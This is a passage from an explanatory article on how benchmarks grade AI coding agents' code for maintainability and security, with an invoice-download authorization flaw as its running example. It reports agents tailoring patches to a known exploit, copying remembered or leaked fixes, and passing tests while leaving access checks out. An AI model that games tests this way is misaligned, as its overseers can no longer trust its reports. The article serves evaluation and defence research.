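Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults, and the other prompt told it to plan before coding. Both lowered erosion and verbosity on average. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average.

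The code still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with cleaner code than it had started with. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt, down from 29 without it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the same number either way, so the drop may depend on the model or be partly due to chance.

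The prompt and the scores also overlap, because the anti-slop instructions warn against single-use variables and large functions, which the scores penalise directly. Lower scores show that the agents followed the instructions, but not that the next developer would find the code easier to change.

### Do the scores predict the cost of later work?

SlopCodeBench can partly test this, because each checkpoint requires a change to the code from the previous one. Orlanski and colleagues calculated the correlations between measures of the code at one checkpoint and the pass rate and cost of running the model at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

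| Measure of the existing code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Rule violations per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint, and only weakly predicts what the attempt will cost. A plain count of lines predicts both better. But programs get longer at every checkpoint, and later checkpoints may cost more simply because there are more requirements to keep working, rather than because long code is hard to change. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare programs of different quality at the same checkpoint of the same problem.

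These weak correlations apply to agents, and people may have more trouble with the same code. An agent can read a 240-line function in one step, whereas a person must keep track of its branches. Borg and colleagues cite their own earlier studies, in which files with lower Code Health had higher maintenance costs and more defects, and new developers took longer to get used to the code. They also report that Code Health matched a public set of maintainability ratings better than two competing scores did. The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which sells the product, so independent replication would be valuable. A correlation across files also doesn't show that cleaning up a particular patch would save money, since the difficulty of some parts of a program may cause both messy code and bugs.

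*Echoes of AI* tested more directly how AI assistance affects the people who later maintain the code. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application. In the first phase, some participants added a feature with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the others each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase, without AI. If AI assistance had made the code less maintainable, the participants who inherited it should have taken longer or produced worse code.

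Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in completion time or code quality. Their statistical model suggested that any advantage of the AI-assisted code was small at most, and very uncertain. The first group had finished a median of 30.7% faster with AI, with no sign that this made the code harder for the next developer to work on.

This result doesn't contradict SlopCodeBench, because the two studies measured different things. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and its participants used assistants to help write code they were responsible for. The second group made only one round of changes, so faults that build up over many rounds had little chance to appear. Borg and colleagues call for new experiments with agents.

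Such an experiment should use different agents to write the code and to extend it. In SlopCodeBench the same agent does both, so a poor result at the fourth checkpoint could come from bad code at the third or from a weak agent at the fourth. If one fixed agent extended programs written by several others, any consistent difference in its results would come from the programs. LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI lists, is based on a related idea and tests whether agents can design libraries that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 48.9%.

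### Which method would catch patch D?

A clone detector would find patch D's 80 copied lines in any repository, but their effect on a repository-wide score depends on the repository's size. In the small invoice service, the copy raised verbosity from 0.07 to 0.44. In the 400,000-line codebase of a median SWE-bench task, the 160 cloned lines (80 originals and their copies) would add only 0.0004. A grader should therefore calculate duplication for the lines the patch adds. In patch D's handler, 80 of the 100 lines are copies. Complexity and linter warnings are much less dependable for detecting copied code, since it may be tidy.

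A structural check in the style of Needle in the Repo would also catch the copying if the person writing the check expected it. The check could require that the invoice's tax calculation appear only once in the project. If it only searched for matching text, it would miss a copy with renamed variables. Somebody would also have to write a new check for every task.

A follow-up task can turn the structural fault into a visible bug. The grader could ask an agent to correct the tax rule, then test both the original invoice page and the PDF. An agent starting from patch D will fail a test if it overlooks one of the copies, which can't happen with patch A. A careful agent might search the project and correct both copies, which would take a little more work but still pass. The grader would need to repeat the task several times from each patch to measure the difference between them.

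The follow-up task also has to involve the duplicated code. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about an earlier 20-problem version of SlopCodeBench, describes a circuit simulator that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote over eight checkpoints. At the third, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read numbers. At the fourth, the program also had to accept an "unknown" value, and the agent added a 75-line near-copy of the function instead of extending the original. It then added more than 4,500 lines to the program without changing either function. A clone detector would have flagged the copy at the fourth checkpoint, but none of the four later tasks required a change to that code.

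## Why do tests miss authorization bypasses and other security flaws?

A functional test checks that a program does what a permitted user asks. Security also depends on the program rejecting requests it shouldn't allow, and the test writer may never have thought of those requests. Two benchmark runs from September and October 2026 scored functionality and security separately. The leading agents wrote working code for more than 80% of tasks, but working code that also passed the security tests for only 25% to 37%.

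### The request nobody tested

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that person may do what they ask. Patch C in the invoice example handles only authentication. In a typical web framework, the difference between patches A and C could be a single condition:

- Patch A looks up the invoice with `find(id=requested_id, owner=current_user)`.
- Patch C looks it up with `find(id=requested_id)`.

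Security engineers call the flaw in patch C an insecure direct object reference. The program takes a record's identifier from the request and fetches the record without checking whether the user is allowed to access it.

Suppose the company has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each, which makes 10 million possible pairs of a customer and an invoice. The download should succeed in the 10,000 pairs where the customer owns the invoice and fail in the other 9,990,000. The hidden test tries one of the 10,000 pairs that should succeed, and patch C would pass on any of them.

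A test suite that makes only permitted requests can detect an authorization check that is too strict. If an agent writes a check that compares the wrong fields and locks customers out of their own invoices, its patch fails, while a patch with no check passes. When such a suite supplies the training reward, an agent is less likely to lose reward by omitting the check than by attempting it.

Coverage tools don't help here either. They report lines that the tests never ran, and the line that matters is missing from patch C.

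A single refusal test would catch patch C, because the patch treats all strangers alike. Other mistakes are harder to catch. A check that admits anyone from the owner's company would pass a test that uses a stranger from a different company. Whoever writes the test has to know exactly who may see an invoice, and that information may not be in the task description.

Agents' own tests can have the same gap. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a program that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The model wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a fault in how its code handled corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But none of its checks tried a malicious file. Its code read the uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let a file control which objects the server created, and all four hidden attacks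 succeeded.

### Scoring function and security separately

Several benchmarks now run one set of tests for function and another for security. The oldest of those compared here, *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), asks models to write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 frameworks, 392 tasks in all. The functional tests send ordinary requests to the running application, and the security tests run attacks written by security experts. One application is a calculator. An easy solution passes the user's text to the language's built-in `eval` function, which runs it as code. This gives the right answer to any sum, but it also runs any code an attacker enters.

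Most of the later benchmarks use flaws from real projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built 186 tasks, called SusVibes, from Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software you want to an agent and accepting the result with little review.) They made each task in four steps:

1. They found a past change that fixed a security flaw and also changed the project's tests.
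2. They went back to the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the flawed feature.
3. Another agent wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the flaw.
4. They used the project's earlier tests to check function and the tests from the fix to check security.

In one of the insecure solutions, the flaw was in the response time, which a functional test may not check. The task was to write the function that checks a password in Django, a web framework. When there is no usable password to compare, the secure version runs a dummy calculation so that the reply takes the usual time. The agent's version returned the correct answer immediately, so an attacker could measure the difference in speed and work out which usernames exist.

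*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes back further, to the change in which a developer first introduced the flaw, and gives the agent the task that the developer was working on. The 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects. They all concern memory-safety flaws, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data, so the results don't cover authorization. The grader runs a known exploit for the original flaw and uses static analysis to look for new flaws.

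More recent results come from Endor Labs, a security vendor, and from Wu, Ge and colleagues. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports Endor Labs' September run. The tasks in that run involve code that past security fixes changed, and the security tests come from those fixes. Endor Labs tells agents to follow good security practice but doesn't mention the fix. Wu, Ge and colleagues took 150 real flaws, 35 of them from Java code at their security experts' own companies, and made three tasks from each, asking the agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security, and the security tests then attack the running program.

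| Benchmark | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Best model on each measure (o1, then o3-mini) | 60% | 35% | About half, across models |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 51% |
| SusVibes | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Endor Labs | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
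| Endor Labs | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| LSCBench (Wu, Ge and colleagues) | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| LSCBench | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |

The rows differ in tasks and instructions as well as models, so they don't form a trend. Endor Labs' own runs give a better comparison over time, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attempted the same tasks with the same agent software. Sol's code worked on 67.6% of tasks and was also secure on 20.1%. Astra scored about 14 points higher on both measures. The share of working solutions that were also secure rose from 30% for Sol to 42% for Astra, so more than half of Astra's working solutions still failed the security tests.

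### Tasks that somebody had already got wrong

These rates don't estimate how often agents' ordinary patches are insecure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and Wu, Ge and colleagues did the same. The functional tests in both studies were therefore known to miss the flaw. In SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, human developers had also introduced a flaw in every task. The results are evidence about what agents do where people have made security mistakes, and they don't show that agents are more careless than people.

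BaxBench didn't select tasks this way, although it did choose applications with potential security flaws. About half of each model's working programs were still open to attack. That figure is a minimum, because a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a program that survives the experts' attacks may have flaws they didn't test for.

A security test can also be too strict, like any test based on one particular fix. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended on details of the developers' solution. Endor Labs excludes tasks from its scores if their security tests require details that nobody is likely to guess. It still runs those tasks to detect agents that remember the fix, and it investigates any agent that passes one.

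The company treats a recalled or copied fix as cheating and removes it from the score. An automatic process flags suspicious solutions, and a language model then classifies each one. This confirmed 17 cases for Fable 5.1, 38 for Claude Opus 5, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. A remembered fix makes a project just as safe as an original one, but the agent may do worse on new code that it can't remember a fix for. Removing these cases therefore makes the score a better guide to new work, provided the language model classifies them accurately.

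Endor Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code. That interest is unlikely to explain the finding, because the other 2026 result comes from a different group and shows an even larger gap. Wu, Ge and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since several of them work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was tested and had also helped to write the tests and task descriptions. Qwen ranked third of six on both measures.

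### Rules that the task never states

Agents avoid some kinds of flaw much more often than others. The table combines results from the six models that Wu, Ge and colleagues tested. The fourth row shows the flaw in patch C, authorization through a user-controlled key. That name comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws.

| Flaw | What secure code does | Works | Works and is secure |
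|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | Passes a user's text to a command as data, so that it can't become a new command | 91.7% | 34.7% |
| Memory safety | Stays within the memory set aside for it | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Incorrect authorization | Applies the right rule about who may act | 95.7% | 20.4% |
| Authorization through a user-controlled key | Checks that this user may have this record | 98.4% | 19.8% |
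| Server-side request forgery | Refuses to fetch addresses that the user shouldn't reach through the server | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leaves private data out of its replies | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The percentages for the user-controlled key come from 126 attempts. The code worked in 124 of them and was also secure in 25, so working code was no sign that the permission check was present. The attempts cover only seven flaws, six in Java programs, so the 19.8% secure rate could be quite different for other projects.

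Wu, Ge and colleagues argue that models do best when the defence is part of writing the code well. In one task, a loop followed a list of references in an image file, and the list was empty in malformed files. Five of the six models handled the empty list safely, as a careful programmer would without thinking about attackers. Models do worst when the defence is a policy that they can't see in the code.

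For example, a task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, asked for a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's own disk. The developers' secure version reads only files inside the models folder. All six models wrote code that would read any file. GPT-5.6 Sol's code passed all 12 functional tests, but all 11 attacks on it succeeded, including one that read the server's list of user accounts.

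Failing a patch for breaking a rule that the task didn't mention is fairer when a developer could infer the rule. The invoice rule is easy to infer, because hardly any company wants its customers to read each other's bills. LocalAI is a harder case, since a developer would have to know which folder the server should be limited to. There were 252 tasks out of 450 that no model secured, and without results from human programmers it is hard to tell how many of those contained enough information to work out the rule.

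Some of the failures are avoidable. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence in the prompt that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 16 to 17 points for two other models, and by about one point for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working code, secure or not, fell by only 1.5 points. The extra sentence hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery.

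Older agents benefited less. SusVibes already included a general security reminder, and Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid. The share of its solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely flaws itself, these shares were 14.5% and 50.0%. A security score is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark also reports the security instructions the agent received.

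### Flaws that survive later changes

All of these benchmarks grade the result of one task. In a 2026 study, DryRun Security instead followed three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as they built two applications through a series of pull requests. One application tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a racing game with online scores. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the prompts described the product and gave no guidance on security.

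All three agents produced broken access control in both applications. In the racing game, Claude's first pull request contained a destructive operation that anyone could trigger without logging in, and its second contained an insecure direct object reference. Both flaws were still there when the project ended. The agent evidently had no reason to return to them while building later features, since neither stops the game from working.

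Another fault shows why testing a security component on its own isn't enough. All three agents wrote correct code to check logins on the game's ordinary web requests, but none connected it to the game's WebSocket, a channel that stays open so the server and browser can exchange messages during play. A test of the login code alone would pass. To find the gap, someone has to open the WebSocket without logging in and see whether the server refuses.

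DryRun reports 143 security issues in 30 pull requests, 26 of which had at least one. It found them with a review tool it sells, so both counts depend on that tool's accuracy. The 143 may count some issues more than once, because the final scans of the six finished applications found 53. The allergy application already had nine issues before the agents added any features. The persistence of particular flaws is more informative than the overall count, although the study did not compare the agents with human developers.

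### When the exploit stops working

In vulnerability repair, the agent has to remove a flaw that somebody has already found. The usual grader tests security with only one attack. It runs the known exploit, an input that crashes the program, and accepts the patch if the program no longer crashes.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this test misses. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. In each case, the project's developers had added tests along with their fix. The grader first checked that the patched program built. It then ran the exploit ten times, followed by the project's older tests and then the developers' new ones.

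| Model | Exploit no longer crashes the program | Older tests pass | Developers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. The older tests caught few of the bad patches.

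One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The function used a sum of numeric type codes to decide whether to treat both endpoints as text. Some mixed pairs produced a misleading sum, so `range(9.9, [])` made PHP handle something that wasn't text as if it were, and crash. Le and colleagues compare two ways to fix this:

- The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types.
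- A more defensive patch leaves the sum in place and raises an error if either endpoint isn't text.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')`, convert `'0'` to a number and return a list. The developers' patch does this, while the defensive one rejects the call. Only the developers' new test, which checks the exact list, distinguishes the two patches.

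The defensive patch fixes the vulnerability but breaks a feature, so a patch can fail the developers' tests without leaving the software open to attack. Other patches may fail because the original flaw can still be reached by another route, or because the developers' test accepts only one of several reasonable behaviours. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be too narrow. 33 is therefore an upper limit on the number of patches that stopped the exploit but were wrong by the developers' tests, and the study doesn't show how many left users exposed.

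*PatchBench* (2026) partly separates these cases by testing each patch with related exploits and with harmless inputs. Of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped the original exploit, 81 failed these tests. In 41, the agent added an incomplete check that typically blocked only the path shown in the crash report. Others deleted the operation that crashed or, like the defensive PHP patch, rejected harmless inputs.

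An agent that can read the exploit may also tailor its patch to that exploit. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the exploit code for the 62 Go bugs, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. With the C and C++ bugs, where most exploits were unreadable binary files, showing the agent the exploit changed neither figure.

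The developers' tests don't protect against leaked answers. In one case, the researchers deliberately left a project's full history in the agent's workspace. The agent searched it for a related bug and found the old change that had fixed it, which used the same approach as the real fix for the new bug. The agent copied that change almost line for line and passed both the exploit test and the developers' tests. Searching the history is sensible in ordinary work, but it makes the result useless for measuring whether the agent could have repaired the bug itself.

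Agents can do well at repair when they have several attempts. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents have to find and fix flaws in real projects without being told the flaw's type or location. The leading agents succeeded in at least one of four attempts on up to 79% of tasks. This rate isn't comparable with the single-attempt rates above, and a user who generates four patches still needs a reliable way to pick a correct one.

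Checking for crashes won't reveal an authorization flaw, because the program keeps running while it returns the wrong data. Suppose a bug report shows that customer 17 downloaded invoice 2051, which belongs to someone else. A grader could repeat that request and check that it is refused, but a patch that blocks only customer 17 would pass, and so would one that blocks every download. The existing test that downloads an invoice as its owner would catch the patch that blocks every download, but catching the one that blocks only customer 17 requires a test in which a different customer requests someone else's invoice.

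## How can a grader check security?

The most dependable way to find a missing authorization check is to send the same request as several users and compare the responses. This works only if the grader knows which users the program should refuse. Static analysis finds many dangerous function calls but rarely finds a missing ownership check. A model-based reviewer can find most missing checks if it examines endpoints (addresses where the program accepts requests) one at a time, but it also flags some correct code.

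### The same request from four callers

Suppose invoice 2051 belongs to one of the company's customers. The grader runs patch C and requests the invoice's PDF four times:

| Caller | Expected result | Patch C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged in | 401 (login required) | 401 |
| The customer who owns the invoice | 200 (success) | 200 |
| Another customer | 404 (not found) | **200, with the invoice** |
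| An administrator | 200 | 200 |

Patch C gives the wrong answer only to the other customer, a caller the hidden tests left out.

The expected 404 avoids revealing that invoice 2051 exists. Some projects would return 403 ("forbidden") instead, which also protects the invoice's contents. Unless the task or the project's conventions specify which code to return, the test should accept either one, or it will fail secure patches.

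*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a scanner that automates such tests. It reads a machine-readable description of the program's endpoints and identifies which objects each test account owns. It then requests one account's objects while logged in as another and compares the response with what the owner receives. Checking the status code alone is not enough, because some programs send error messages with the code 200. For a request that changes or deletes something, the grader should also check that the object is intact afterwards.

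### Where the expected results come from

The task description doesn't mention administrators. The version of patch A shown in the previous section finds only the current user's invoices, so an administrator who requested another user's invoice would get a 404. Whether that is a fault depends on the company's rules.

A written policy is the best source. If it says that customers may read their own invoices and administrators may read all of them, a grader can fill in the whole table from it. Without a policy, even patch C isn't certain to be wrong. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example in *ABSENTIA*, a function that fetches an invoice by its number alone. They point out that the function would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

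The grader can also use the reference fix as a source by sending it the same four requests and recording the responses. This would settle the question about administrators. But if the developer forgot the ownership check, patch C would match the fix.

The grader can also look at sibling routes, meaning other requests the program accepts for the same kind of object. If viewing, emailing and deleting an invoice all require ownership, downloading it probably should too. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, turn this idea into a rule:

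1. Group the routes by the resource in their address, such as invoices.
2. Drop groups that are normally public, such as login and documentation.
3. In each group of at least four routes, find the most common guard, which is a permission check attached to the route.
4. If at least 90% of the group has that guard, flag any route that lacks it and can create, change or delete data.

The rule found nothing in 336 pieces of code by two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or in 43 public projects written largely by AI. Mothukuri and Parizi explain that most of these projects apply authentication to the whole application, not route by route. The rule's thresholds also prevent it from flagging anything in a group of fewer than ten routes. In a group of four with one guard missing, for example, only 75% of the routes have the guard, which is too few to trigger the rule. It would ignore patch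 C whatever the group's size, because downloading an invoice changes no data.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version of this comparison in a larger tool called FLINT. It flags an endpoint when at least two siblings have a stronger check that FLINT has verified. This exposed a real flaw in a plugin for the chat program Mattermost, where deleting or editing a comment required ownership but restoring a deleted one didn't. In a test with 41 known flaws, though, the comparison found only one that the rest of the tool had missed.

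Sibling routes often share the same flaw. Yang and colleagues read FLINT's 37 highest-ranked warnings about endpoints in the same files as known flaws, and 24 of them repeated the known flaw. If the sibling routes have a check, a grader has good reason to expect one on the new route, but the new route may still need one even if its siblings have none.

A grader can also infer permissions from how the running application behaves. In a controlled benchmark, the method in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) caught every unauthorized request but also flagged 34% of the legitimate ones. Its reported scores imply that only about four in ten alerts were correct. That error rate may be acceptable for suggesting rows of the table to a person, but not for rejecting patches automatically.

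### Why static analysis finds injections but not missing owners

Security scanners are good at finding injection flaws, in which a user's text reaches a dangerous operation and changes what it does. A rule can list the functions that read user input and the operations that must not receive it unchecked, and the scanner looks for a path from the first to the second. The same rule works for every program written in the same language.

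Duarte and colleagues tested the scanner CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small programs, some with known injection flaws and others that look similar but are safe. In Java, CodeQL caught essentially all the flawed programs but also flagged 51% of the safe ones. The gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate was 49 percentage points in Java but only about 18 in Python.

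The same researchers collected 30 published authorization flaws from 25 open-source projects. Neither CodeQL nor Semgrep, another widely used scanner, found any of them. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the flawed versions, but only 66 concerned the right file or route, and none described the flaw.

The flaw in Patch C is hard for a scanner to detect because the lookup, `find(id=requested_id)`, is ordinary code. A rule that flagged every lookup by ID would also flag harmless ones, such as fetching a public help page. The lookup is wrong only because invoices have owners and nothing else in the program stops a stranger from reaching someone else's invoice. An ownership check could be in a different file, in code that runs before the invoice handler, so the scanner would need to know the company's policy and examine the request's whole route through the code.

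A project's developers can write their own rule, for example that every invoice lookup must include the owner. This rule would catch patch C but would need an exception for the administrators' pages, and they would have to write similar rules for every other kind of object.

### What a scanner found in patches that passed

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, used scanning to look for security flaws in patches that had passed functional checks. They gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable results. Each result went through four levels of checking:

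- **L0:** the code has no syntax errors.
- **L1:** it passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- **L2:** Bandit, a scanner for Python, reports no high-severity problem.
- **L3:** a risk score stays below 15.

The risk score adds points for places where the code reads outside input and for dangerous operations. A dangerous operation adds more points if the patch also reads outside input, and still more if the operation matches the flaw the agent was supposed to fix. The score rises by ten if the original flaw's pattern is still present, and falls by up to ten for safe practices such as validating input.

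Suppose a patch reads text from a web request (4 points) and passes it to a system command (10 points). Both multipliers apply, so the score is 4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 + 10 = 33.5. Even with the full ten-point deduction, the score stays well above 15.

252 patches passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the others. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and confirmed 170 as security failures. Of these, 131 were clear and 39 were partial, meaning the agent had attempted a defence but left a plausible way around it. The other 82 patches, about a third of those flagged, were false alarms. The manual review was also uncertain, because two researchers independently classified 35 of the cases and agreed on 28.

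In one confirmed failure, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

The study can't show how many insecure patches the scanner missed, because nobody reviewed the patches that passed all four levels. Bandit and the risk score both work by recognising risky patterns. In 22 of the confirmed failures, an entire security control was missing. Those 22 had an average risk score of only 5.8, so most of them must have reached the reviewers because Bandit had flagged something.

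Under these rules, patch C would score 4 points for reading a web request, and it contains no dangerous call for Bandit to report, so it would pass all four levels.

### Security tests written by models

Writing attacks by hand for every task takes expertise, so some researchers have language models write them. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, generate whole tasks this way, using five agents:

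1. A researcher studies one type of flaw and how people exploit and fix it.
2. An architect designs an application in which the flaw could plausibly occur.
3. A test strategist plans attacks and checks of normal use.
4. An engineer builds the application, plants the flaws and writes the tests.
5. A reviewer inspects the result and sends problems back.

A fixed program then decides whether to accept the task. The reference solution must score 100 out of 100, and at least half of the points must depend on security. The flawed version given to agents must pass the functional tests but score between 15 and 75 overall. The program also scores deliberately weakened copies of the reference solution, each of which must lose at least 20 points. If a task fails, the agents get up to ten rounds to repair it, but they may not weaken the tests.

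The evaluated agent must find and fix the flaws without being told where they are. Luo and colleagues produced 353 tasks in six programming languages, spending about $0.64 per task on model use. The best agent fixed every flaw in 28.33% of the tasks.

SecProbe also chooses which tasks to use next. It estimates each agent's ability θ, each task's difficulty β and how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones, α. The chance that an agent succeeds is then

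*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

An attempt at a task provides information about an agent's ability in proportion to α²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of solving the task and α is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. This is greatest when *p* is 50%, where a task is about five times as informative as an equally sharp one that the agent has a 95% chance of solving. SecProbe identifies the ability levels it has measured least precisely and selects or generates tasks to suit them. It reached its target precision after generating 244 tasks, compared with 328 when it chose the type of task at random. This reduces the number of tasks needed to compare agents but doesn't make the verdict on any single patch more accurate.

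A failed repair may correct how the program handles input but leave a faulty authorization decision unchanged. For example, an agent might stop a file path from leading outside the permitted folder but keep an exception that lets some users read other people's files inside it. Luo and colleagues classified 253 failed repairs and found that 52 had missed rules of this general kind, about who may act, which values the program allows or what must happen first.

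They also warn that the agent's own tests can miss such an omission when a different check produces the expected refusal. Access tests can have the same fault. If a grader tests patch C by having a stranger request an invoice that doesn't exist, the patch correctly returns 404 and passes. The request has to be valid except for who is making it, so the grader should first confirm that the owner can download the invoice.

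A security expert judged that 8 of 100 patches that passed the generated tests were still incomplete. This suggests that generated tests can miss incomplete patches, but the tasks are synthetic and small, with a median of about 1,000 lines of code. The same model was used for all five roles, so an attack it missed could be absent from both the tests and the reference solution.

### Freezing the tests before the code exists

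A model that has seen a patch may write tests that suit that patch. SecGent, the system in Al Mamun and Uddin's *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), avoids this by having a model write the tests before any code exists. It first has a model generate a hypothetical insecure solution to the task, then searches the catalogue of software weaknesses with that text and passes on the five best matches. These included the relevant weakness in 89.1% of 119 tasks, compared with 47.1% when the search used only the task description.

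A testing agent then writes one functional test and one security test, and the system freezes both. The coding agent writes its solution without seeing them. If a test fails, the coding agent can propose repairs, but the system keeps a repair only if it improves one of the two test scores without lowering the other.

The functional test is meant to catch defences that go too far, like the defensive PHP patch in the previous section. In one task, a program had to store values in a web header without letting an attacker insert extra lines. One solution blocked the attack but also rejected `en-US, en;q=0.9`, an ordinary list of preferred languages.

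With Claude Sonnet 5.5, SecGent's solutions passed the benchmark's separate functional and security tests 92.1% of the time. That figure measures the code, not the accuracy of SecGent's own tests. Its validator checks that each test is well formed and can run, but not that the expected result is right. Freezing a wrong test applies the same mistake to every solution. The weakness catalogue can be used to choose a test of whether users can reach each other's records, but it includes no rules for who is allowed to read an invoice.

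A grader can still work in the same order. If it finalizes the access table before any agent submits a patch, nobody can adjust the expected results to suit a particular one.

### How well do models find missing checks?

Yang and colleagues compared several detectors on 69 endpoints with published access-control flaws, using the versions from before and after each fix. A good detector flags the flawed version but not the fixed one.

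| Method | Flawed versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (Go projects excluded) | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Model given selected code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| FLINT, highest-ranked findings | 47.9% | 4.5% |

The percentages are averages across 35 repositories. All the model-based methods used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so "Claude Code" and "Codex CLI" refer only to the agent software. The agents' main advantage over the model in the third row was that they could search the whole repository.

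In FLINT, the model lists the data an endpoint touches and the checks that protect it. A conventional program then verifies whether each check restricts the requesting user's access to the specific object, to guard against checks that only look right. For example, one application let users delete access tokens, which other programs use to connect to it. The code checked whether the user was allowed to delete the token, but it treated the token as belonging to whoever made the request, so it approved everyone. The model in the third row of the table missed this flaw, but both coding agents found it.

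A tool can flag the right endpoint partly by luck, without locating the flaw. On 41 newly discovered flaws, Codex CLI flagged 40 endpoints but pointed to within five lines of the vulnerable operation in only 23. FLINT flagged 33 and identified the right operation in 28.

Duarte and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they asked an agent to look for authorization flaws, it found only 3 of 30. But the agent had to audit a whole repository, with a median of 220 routes, and it usually ended the audit long before its limit of 200 turns. When the researchers gave the same model one route at a time, it found 18 of the flaws, and 19 when it also had to state the rule each route should enforce and describe a request that would violate that rule.

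Grading a patch is easier because the changes are known. The grader can direct the reviewer to the affected routes, including routes that call a changed function in another file.

False alarms are still a serious problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches lack a necessary permission check and the reviewer performs like Claude Code in the table. It would correctly flag 92 patches and wrongly flag about 111, so more than half of its warnings would be false. Duarte and colleagues' route-by-route system produced an average of 77 reports per flawed version. A stronger model confirmed about half of a sample of these reports, and a security researcher working blind confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

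The answers also vary between runs. When Duarte and colleagues repeated their analysis five times on eight of the smaller cases, a single run found the flaw 68% of the time, but all five runs found it in only half the cases.

Bai and colleagues report that reviewer agents built into several of their systems rarely caught the 170 confirmed flaws. This is weak evidence of how often such reviewers catch flaws in general, because the study included only flaws that survived to the final patch.

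### Running the reviewer's warnings as tests

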